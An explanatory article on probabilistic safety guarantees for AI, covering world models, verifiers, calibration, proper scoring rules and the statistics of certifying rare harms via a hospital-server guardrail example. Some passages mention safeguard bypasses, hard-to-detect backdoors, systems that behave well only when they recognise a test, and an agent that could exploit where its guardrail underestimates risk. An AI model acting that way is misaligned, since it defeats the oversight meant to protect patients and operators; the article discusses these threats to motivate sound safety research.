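# Probabilistic safety guarantees for AI and the calibrated, consistent world models they need

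## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim, derived from stated assumptions, that the probability of a specified harm is at most some number. Makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already have to justify such numbers, and some AI researchers want the same from developers of powerful AI systems. Some proposals aim for formal proof, while others would continually estimate risk and block dangerous actions as they come up. All of them depend on probability estimates, so it matters what those probabilities refer to and where they come from.

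A simple case is a guardrail, a check that estimates the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the agent manages a hospital's servers and proposes one million actions a year. The hospital has specified what it counts as serious harm, such as losing patient records beyond recovery, and will accept at most a 1% chance of any such harm in the year. At that limit, serious harm would occur about once a century. Call the harm event H, which either happens or does not for each action. Dividing the 1% equally among the actions gives each a maximum risk of 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this limit keeps the year's risk within 1% even if the risks are connected.

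### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a common name to several research programmes of this sort and divided the task into three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper traces this division to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

The world model is a mathematical description that gives probabilities for what happens after an action. For the server agent, it has to give probabilities for the state of the backups tomorrow if a particular command runs on a particular machine now. Without a world model, one can still prove facts about the agent's outputs, such as that it never issues a delete command, but nothing about their consequences. The model can leave out most of the world as long as it has enough detail to represent H. Formally,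 it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A set with more than one distribution expresses Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend one particular probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by listing what a member of staff might do, assigning no probabilities to the list, and requiring the specification to hold for every entry.

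The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. In the hospital's case that number is the probability of H, and it should be at most 10⁻⁸ per action. The main difficulty is defining "harm". Under one definition that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, an event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. They admit that applying this in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Depending on the default, an action that fails to save an already dying disk may not count as harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a research programme at ARIA (the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency), gives a similar example, an upper bound on the probability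 of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

The verifier is the procedure that computes or bounds the specification's number for a given agent and world model. It can run once before deployment or, like the guardrail, check each output at run time. The agent passes if the result lies in the permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

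| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition and preference | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models; people can test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
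| 3 | Probabilistic causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with random contents, plus automated evaluations |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Probabilistic logic on top, neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Black-box fuzzing: a tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
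| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Many small parts that an AI writes and humans audit | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | The same eventual coverage, with white-box search of the likeliest trouble first |
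| 8 | – | – | Coverage with a known bound on what remains unchecked at any finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

The top level of the world-model scale also has no model. That degree of rigour may suit a sensor, but it is not achievable for anything involving people. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow one system to mix levels. A bound that depends on both the sensor and the people will still have the weaknesses of the weaker model.

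The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows an asymptotic guarantee (level 6 or 7 on the verifier scale), meaning an estimate that would converge on a true bound given unlimited computation. For strong guarantees, however, the paper that gives this definition calls for level 8, 9 or 10. The server guardrail has to decide now, and even if the hospital knows that the guardrail's estimate would eventually converge, it doesn't know how far off the estimate is today.

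Even a level 10 proof depends on the world model, and the chance of a model error grows with the number of steps. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, and someone proves that the agent stays safe as long as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues then put the probability that the agent stays safe in the real world over n steps at no less than (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million steps and a p of one in a million, this lower bound is about 37%. The actual probability may be higher, because a model error need not cause harm, but the proof guarantees only the 37%. Raising the guarantee to 99% over the same million steps requires a p of about 10⁻⁸, the same as the harm budget for a single action.

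### The form of the claim

Written out, a guarantee looks like this:

> P(H | action, context) ≤ ε, except with probability δ, if assumptions A hold.

The context is the information available when the agent proposes the action. ε is the maximum allowed probability of harm, here 10⁻⁸, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A is the set of all assumptions in the derivation, such as that the true theory of how the servers behave is among those the model includes.

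A tiny ε gives little protection if δ is large, because the harm probability could be anything up to 1 when the bound fails. If one failure can invalidate the bound for the whole year, then in the worst case a δ of 1% uses up the hospital's entire allowance, however small ε is. The guarantee includes no probability that the assumptions A hold. If they are false, the inequality may still be true, but the derivation gives no reason to believe it.

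"Probability" can mean at least four different things in a sentence of this form. For the server agent they would read as follows:

- Outcomes in the world: of all the occasions on which the agent runs this command in this situation, at most one in a hundred million ends in serious harm.
- Samples of data: if the engineers collected their data afresh many times and recomputed the bound each time, the bound would be too low in at most 1% of the repetitions.
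- Degrees of belief: someone who started from these prior weights and saw these data should put the probability of harm at 10⁻⁸ or less.
- Training runs: if the developer repeated the training with fresh random choices, at most 1% of the runs would produce a dangerous guardrail.

Counting incidents could in principle refute the claim about outcomes. The claim about belief is calculated from the prior and the data, and the calculation can be correct even when harm is common. The claims about data and training runs describe a procedure rather than the hospital's own guardrail, which came from one dataset and one run and is either dangerous or not.

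Published theorems combine these meanings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm under the true theory, which is a probability of outcomes, while its δ is a probability over the data that the world might have produced. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero in which a predictor with no goals of its own estimates the risk. The paper bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, but it measures danger by the beliefs that the data support, not by true frequencies. The bound therefore combines a probability over training runs with a degree of belief. It cannot be read directly as an accident rate because, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note, their theorems do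 not settle whether those beliefs adequately reflect the relevant hazards.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

Degrees of belief enter these arguments through Bayes' rule. A theory is one complete hypothesis about how the observations, and harm, come about. The prior gives each theory a weight before the data come in, and the posterior is the weight afterwards:

> P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all theories)

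Take two theories about a cleanup script that the agent wants to run. If the script is sound, a run causes serious harm with probability 10⁻⁹. If it has a certain fault, the probability is 10⁻³. The prior gives the sound theory 99% and the fault theory 1%. The hospital's log shows 1,000 earlier runs and no harm. Such a log is practically certain if the script is sound, and has probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368 if it is faulty. The posterior weight of the fault theory is therefore

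> (0.01 × 0.368) ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.368) ≈ 0.0037.

The posterior predictive harm probability is the average over both theories, weighted by their posteriors: 0.0037 × 10⁻³ + 0.9963 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. That is 370 times the budget, so the guardrail blocks the script. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from a theory that is almost certainly false. About 7,000 clean runs would bring the estimate under the 10⁻⁸ budget, but only because this toy example has no theory with an intermediate harm rate, such as one in a million. Those runs would be almost no evidence against such a theory.

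The 3.7 in a million combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. More logs reduce the ignorance about whether the script is faulty. But even someone who knew it was faulty could not predict which run would do the damage, because that depends on chance, which more logs do not remove.

The distinction doesn't change the risk of a single run, but it greatly changes the risk over a year. Suppose the agent runs the script a million times and nobody intervenes. If the 3.7 in a million were pure chance, the probability of at least one serious harm would be about 98%. With the two theories it is about 0.5%, because most likely the script is sound and the year passes without serious harm. If the script isn't sound, the hospital should expect around a thousand harms. The yearly risk is therefore within the 1% target, even though each run far exceeds its equal share of that target.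 Splitting the target equally across runs is safe but sometimes stricter than necessary.

Averaging can also understate the risk. If the script is faulty, the true risk per run is about 270 times the average. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a vote may overrule that member. The committee's highest harm estimate cannot understate the risk. Their harm bound builds on this idea but also accounts for how plausible each theory is.

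### Why proponents want more than tests

Developers mostly check their systems by evaluation and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour before release. Finding a failure is informative, but Dalrymple and colleagues object that finding none doesn't yield a defensible estimate of the risk. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its public release. An attacker could even plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Inferring safety from tests also assumes that deployment will resemble the tests, which is doubtful when powerful AI itself changes the circumstances, or when a system can recognise a test and behave well for its duration. Even without these problems, a harm rate of 10⁻⁸ is far too low to observe in any ordinary number of trials.

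Proponents compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

More recent evidence supports the complaint about tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one medical setting, models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Results that vary this much cannot support a claim about the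 eighth decimal place.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recommends that developers state expected misbehaviour rates before release and then compare them with the rates users encounter. Unlike most theoretical bounds, these are probabilities of outcomes that anyone with the usage data can check. But the check works only for misbehaviour that happens often enough to be counted, and the method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, like the one on the hospital's servers.

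### The case that strong guarantees are out of reach

Critics of the whole programme argue that proofs apply to mathematical systems rather than physical ones. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that for AI in the physical world, we will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Its main example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, so flawless code would still leave about 80% of it. Biology looks even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

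*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that world models only move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is fair, though stating assumptions explicitly makes them easier to challenge without making them more likely to be true. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan with decent odds, while the hospital needs to cover every route to harm, down to a probability of 10⁻⁸.

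Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, argued instead in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems so that verification is possible. A second commenter accepted this for properties of the program itself, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. But the commenter saw no way to prove that a program's innocent-looking requests will not trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and much the same problem applies to the hospital's agent.

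The dispute is partly about how much proponents are promising. Another commenter complained that the critique demands simulations of whole human bodies, when Dalrymple and colleagues list narrower targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple describes the world model as a basis for proofs, not a simulator. The result is a proof that, if our science is true, the probability of some bad event is small. This is the form given above, with science as A. He estimates that the tasks people could specify tightly enough for a boxed superintelligence to do safely account for 5 to 12% of GDP.

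The £59 million programme that Dalrymple started has narrowed its scope. It cancelled a planned phase of applications to physical infrastructure and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any finding that the guarantees were infeasible. Still, software is the domain where the critics already accept that proofs work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current methods of quantitative verification are neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems.

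Even according to the Mars-lander critique, formal models might yield very rough estimates of failure rates, though these should not be called guarantees. A probabilistic guarantee does not offer certainty, so the remaining dispute is whether anyone can defend a figure as small as 10⁻⁸, and the assumptions behind it, for an agent acting in the open world.

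## Calibration and what it leaves open

A single action either causes harm or does not, so its outcome cannot show whether an estimate of 1% was right. Over many actions, one can compare the estimates with how often harm occurs. A forecaster is calibrated if harm follows about 10% of the actions to which it assigns a 10% chance of harm, and likewise for every other probability.

The survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, gives the formal definition. Let x be the information about an action, let y be 1 if the harm event H occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the forecaster's estimate. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever gives,

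> P(y = 1 | p(x) = v) = v.

Calibration applies to groups of actions that receive the same estimate, not to individual actions. Two calibrated forecasters can give the same action estimates of 60% and 30%, because each averages over a different group. Calibration also depends on the population of actions, so a forecaster that was calibrated on last year's server commands may not be calibrated on this year's.

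### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. This is far more dangerous than the hospital would accept, but it keeps the numbers simple. Forecaster A assigns every action a 1% probability of harm. Forecaster B assigns 50% to 180 actions, 90 of them harmful, and about 0.1% to the other 9,820, 10 of them harmful. Both are calibrated. If the guardrail blocks every action rated above 2%, it lets all 100 harmful actions through when it uses A, but only 10 when it uses B, though it then also blocks 90 harmless actions.

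Scoring rules can tell the two apart. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of estimate and outcome. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, it is proper if a forecaster who believes q can expect no smaller penalty than by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected penalty. The two best-known examples are the Brier score, (p − y)², and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For the Brier score, the expected penalty of someone who believes q and reports p is

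> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest at p = q. The absolute error |p − y| looks just as natural but is not proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so whenever q is below one half, the best report is zero. A developer who trained a guardrail on absolute error would be teaching it to call every rare harm impossible.

A's Brier score is (100 × 0.99² + 9,900 × 0.01²) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0099. B's is about 0.0055. The difference comes entirely from how well they separate harmful from harmless actions, as a standard decomposition shows. Write ō for the overall frequency of harm and o(v) for its frequency among actions with estimate v. Then

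> Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − average of (o(v) − ō)² + average of (v − o(v))².

The first term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which no forecaster can change. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecaster sorts actions into groups with different harm rates. The third is the calibration error, also known as reliability. A scores 0.0099 − 0 + 0, and B scores 0.0099 − 0.0044 + 0. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. With natural logarithms, the log scores are about 0.056 for A and 0.020 for B.

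A good total score doesn't guarantee calibration, because high resolution can make up for poor reliability. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal for rare harms. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, and one forecaster says one in a hundred million while another says one in ten thousand. Both are wrong by a factor of 100. The overestimate is the safer mistake, but its expected Brier penalty is 10,000 times that of the underestimate, and its expected log penalty is about 26 times as large.

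*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a score that lets the user choose how many times worse an underestimate counts than an overestimate by the same factor. No setting of the score achieves this ratio for arbitrarily small errors, so the user must also choose the smallest error that matters.

### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A needs to know only the overall harm rate to be calibrated, and a forecaster who randomises can do without even that. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks an algorithm. Any deterministic algorithm is miscalibrated on some sequence, but a randomised one can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on every sequence.

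One way to do this is to use a grid of possible forecasts, such as every whole percentage from 0% to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster tallies whether events have happened more or less often than it implied. Events can't happen too rarely at 0% or too often at 100%. So unless some forecast is exactly on target, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where events have been too frequent at the lower one and too rare at the higher one. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with probabilities set so that the expected changes in the errors nearly cancel whatever happens next. This method uses only the tallies, so the forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology to forecast rain or anything about servers to forecast harm.

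Foster and Vohra's method converges slowly. According to Gopalan and Hu, its total error over T forecasts grows like T^(2/3), so its average error shrinks like T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, reaching an average error of 1% takes about a million forecasts, and reaching 10⁻⁸ takes about 10²⁴.

Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the problem with an example in which rainy and sunny days alternate. One forecaster gives the chance of rain as 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and is right every day. Another always says 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Since anyone can guarantee calibration whatever the weather, Foster and Hart doubt that it is a good test of expertise. In a safety case, a long record of calibrated risk estimates is therefore weak evidence that the guardrail has a good model of the world.

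### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster makes a forecast each day and learns the outcome before making the next. All the forecasts come from one coherent probability distribution, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A critic picks a test set of days, using any rule that settles whether a day counts before that day's outcome is known. The test set might contain all days with a forecast near 30%, or only days that follow rain. The forecaster must assign probability one to the difference between the frequency of events in the test set and the average forecast going to zero if the set grows without limit. This is because each day's error has an expected value of zero under the forecaster's own distribution,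 given everything that came before, so the errors average out.

The probability in this theorem is the forecaster's own. Joseph Kadane pointed out in a published comment that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day is coherent. That person expects to be calibrated but will soon be wrong.

Dawid also gives conditions under which the forecasts do become calibrated. The forecaster's model must include the true distribution, the prior must not rule it out, and some technical conditions must hold. The first two requirements make up the assumption of realizability, without which coherence does not guarantee calibration.

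Failures of realizability can be hard to spot. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who assumes that events are independent with some fixed unknown rate. If harm occurs in 1% of actions overall, the forecasts settle at 1% and look calibrated. But if harms cluster, so that the rate is 20% immediately after a harm, a critic who selects only those moments finds the forecasts 20 times too low.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling because it requires a coherent forecaster to give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, however much evidence of miscalibration accumulates. A forecaster whose median temperatures have been too low on 80% of days for years, and who corrects for this, is incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distribution as tentative and replace it when it conflicts with reality, and said his confidence in coherence as a universal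 theory was "shaken". Kadane replied that no finite run of days contradicts a claim about the limit, and that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible run. He conceded that nobody could write such a prior down.

The theorem also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events (one whose order doesn't affect the probabilities) only if it regards them all as independent. A guardrail gets no feedback on what a blocked action would have done, and feedback on some of the harms it allowed may arrive only months later.

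Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a one-page paper, showed that none is. Suppose the real probability of each event depends on its forecast x, and equals x + ½ if x is at most ½ and 1 − x otherwise. An event with a forecast of 1% then has a real probability of 51%. The forecast and the real probability never agree under this rule, so for every prior there is a world in which it is miscalibrated.

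Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), argues that forecasters typically fail to be calibrated, even by a weak standard. The standard requires only that forecasts of snow be right on average over the days when they are at least 50%, and also over the days when they are below 50%. The argument can be put as a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days. On each of her turns, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error on one of the two kinds of day is at least 25 percentage points. Failure is typical in the topological sense because this strategy leaves the forecaster miscalibrated on the finished sequence, whatever the first player does. Belot thinks this puts every prior "under a cloud", since Bayesians have to be certain that they will be calibrated, even though calibration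 is rare among the possible sequences.

Belot (2013) extended this charge from calibration to convergence on the truth. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that his topological standard is self-defeating, because it demands extreme prior opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem but atypical for some problems in any sufficiently complex class.

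Topological typicality is not a probability, and Belot himself sees no special problem for a practising statistician. In Oakes's construction, Nature chooses outcomes in response to the forecasts, which the weather does not do. The construction seems more worrying for AI safety, because an agent that learned where its guardrail's estimates are too low could likewise choose its actions in response to them.

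### Groups, decisions and simulated outcomes

Theoretical computer scientists have proposed several stronger requirements, each of which repairs a different weakness of plain calibration.

Multicalibration deals with errors that average out across different kinds of case. Suppose 100 of the 9,820 actions that forecaster B rates at 0.1% touch the backups, and all 10 remaining harms are among them. B is perfectly calibrated overall, but the real risk of a backup action is 10%, about 100 times B's estimate. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require a forecaster to be calibrated, up to some tolerance, within every group in a chosen collection, which may be very large and include overlapping groups. In the simplest case, the collection contains every group that some class of simple programs can pick out from the data. If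 the actions that touch the backups are one of these groups, B fails the requirement. A forecaster that met it would have to give those 100 actions about 10%, so the 2% threshold would block them and prevent all the remaining harms.

The algorithm starts with any forecaster and searches for a group in which the observed frequency, among cases given similar estimates, is too far from those estimates. It shifts those estimates to match the observed frequency, then searches again. It stops after a limited number of corrections, and the resulting forecaster is nearly as accurate as the original, or better.

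The search is the hard part. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding some rule that correlates with noisy labels whenever a rule in a given class does. Groups must also make up some minimum share of the population, and their algorithm needs more data as that share shrinks, which is a serious limitation for rare kinds of action.

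*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when the number of groups may grow as the tolerated error shrinks, the number of examples needed grows as the inverse cube of that error, compared with the inverse square for plain calibration. At a tolerated error of 1%, that is on the order of a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of groups, the inverse square is enough.

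A guardrail might predict which of many kinds of damage an action will do. Calibrating its whole distribution over these kinds would take an amount of data that grows exponentially with their number. Weaker forms of calibration, such as checking only the most likely kind, don't guarantee good decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes an intermediate requirement called decision calibration. For a given set of loss functions and decision rules, the average loss that a user computes from the forecasts must equal the average loss the user actually incurs. Users then cannot do better by switching to another rule in the set, and they know their average loss in advance. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted image classifiers in this way, decisions on skin lesions improved.

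This still doesn't distinguish A from B. Suppose a harm is 50 times as bad for the hospital as blocking an action, as a 2% threshold implies. Using A, the hospital allows every action, expects a loss of 10,000 × 1% × 50 = 5,000, and loses 5,000. Using B, it expects a loss of 680 and loses 680. A passes the test for this decision because the hospital can do no better with A's forecasts alone. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds on average, not for each individual decision. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) found that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, although it needs only a moderate amount of data.

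Outcome indistinguishability addresses a more basic puzzle, namely what the probability of an unrepeatable event could mean. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, treat the forecaster as a simulator. For each case, one draws a fake outcome with the stated probability. The forecaster passes if no auditor from a given class can tell the fake outcomes from the real ones by more than a small margin. There are four versions, which differ in what the auditor may see:

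- only the cases and their outcomes
- the forecaster's estimate for each case as well
- the forecaster's answers to any further queries
- its full code.

An auditor who sees the estimates in effect checks multicalibration. An auditor who can also query the forecaster learns more, such as how it treats cases similar to those in the sample, but this audit is much harder for the forecaster to pass. Under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, a forecaster may have to be far larger than its auditors to pass when they can query it or read its code.

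A forecaster can pass the audit and still miss a great deal. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which half of all cases are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every case passes there. This makes sense as a definition of the best feasible forecast, but an agent with more computing power than the guardrail's auditors might be able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. An audit can also miss rare harms because it permits some margin of error. If harm occurs once in a hundred million actions, a forecaster that always predicts zero differs from reality by only 10⁻⁸, so it passes any audit with a wider margin.

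### What a threshold needs

A guardrail uses its estimates in only one way: it allows the actions below the threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) gives an exact formula for the risk that remains. If o(v) is again the frequency of harm at estimate v, then among the allowed actions

> frequency of harm = average estimate + average of (o(v) − v).

With perfect calibration the second term is zero, so the risk stays below the threshold. If the estimates are too low, the second term is positive and can be far larger than the threshold. Errors in estimates above the threshold make no difference, since the guardrail blocks an action whether its estimated risk is 50% or 90%.

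Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gap between o(v) and v over all actions. This measure can miss large relative errors in small risks. Suppose a forecaster C agrees with B on the 180 suspicious actions but gives the other 9,820 a risk of 10⁻⁸. About one in a thousand of those 9,820 actually causes harm, so C's estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000. Yet C's expected calibration error is only 0.1 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.0055, the same as B's to four decimal places, and it beats A on the log score as well. At the hospital's limit of 10⁻⁸, relying on A would block every action, while relying on C would allow 10 harmful ones.

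A calibration error averaged over all actions can hide large errors in the range that matters if few actions fall there. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that takes the worst case over all intervals of estimates, which suits decisions that depend on a threshold. But the measure limits the average error within an interval only to the overall figure divided by the share of actions whose estimates fall there. If the overall figure is 0.1% and the interval contains one action in a thousand, the measure allows an average error of up to 100% in that interval.

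The expected calibration error is also unstable. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases and the forecaster always says 75%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts are instead very slightly lower where the event will happen and very slightly higher where it won't, the error jumps from zero to about 0.375. They also show that data often cannot give a reliable estimate of this error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that a modest sample can estimate and that limits the damage to any user's decisions. It should make calibration scores more trustworthy, but the overall figure can still be small when there is an error like C's.

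A guarantee needs a one-sided condition. For every relevant kind of situation S, and every estimate v up to the threshold,

> P(H | S, estimate = v) ≤ v.

Overestimates of risk are allowed, since they only block work unnecessarily. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) develops similarly one-sided tests for forecasts that come as a range of values. These tests never reject a model for making its ranges too wide. One of them can barely detect a systematic bias in the centre of the range, so a one-sided test also has to be sensitive to the kind of error that matters.

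The condition has to hold in each kind of situation because the mix of actions can change. Forecaster B was right about its 9,820 low-risk actions as a whole but wrong about the 100 that touched the backups. If the agent then proposes 5,000 similar backup actions, B's estimates imply about 5 harms, but the hospital should expect 500.

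## What testing can certify about rare harms

The most direct way to find out whether an agent causes harm less than once in a hundred million actions is to let it act and count. Suppose the hospital's agent has taken n actions without harm. Suppose also that the actions were independent, each with the same probability p of harm, and representative of the actions still to come. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p makes this less than 5%, the engineers can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest p that they can't reject is the solution of

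> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that p is at most 10⁻⁸, the hospital needs 300 million clean trials, which take 300 years at a million actions a year. Even then, δ is 5%, which is too high for a hospital that accepts only a 1% chance of harm in a year. Lowering δ to 0.1% replaces the 3 with 6.9, so the test takes about 690 years. If one harm occurs during the test, the bound at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs more trials.

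### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers had already run into this problem by 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published that year, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is hardly enough for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

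Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could get there sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-computer target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fix removes less of the risk. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

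Littlewood and Strigini got equally discouraging results from Bayes' rule. Take an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has seen a system run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer,

> P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A clean record of any length therefore gives only even odds of another clean period equally long. If we count actions instead of hours, a 99% chance of a clean year requires 99 million clean actions first, which takes 99 years at a million actions a year. This is less than the 300 years required by the rule of three because the formula averages over possible harm rates, whereas the rule of three sets an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence.

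The developer's track record adds little. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, and even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

Faster computers have made it more practical to run this many trials. At ten simulated actions per second, 300 million trials take just under a year. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that once tests are easy to run, confidence depends on whether the test environment and the procedure for recognising failures can be trusted. The hospital would test its agent on simulated servers, and that simulation is a world model. If it cannot represent some way of losing the backups, the tests will not reveal it, however many are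 run.

Other writers have often read Littlewood and Strigini as claiming a fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can show, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified a simple safety mechanism or run similar systems for years. A standard Bayesian analysis would turn this knowledge into a complete prior over harm rates, but nobody can justify every detail of such a prior. When tests show few or no failures, those details largely determine the answer.

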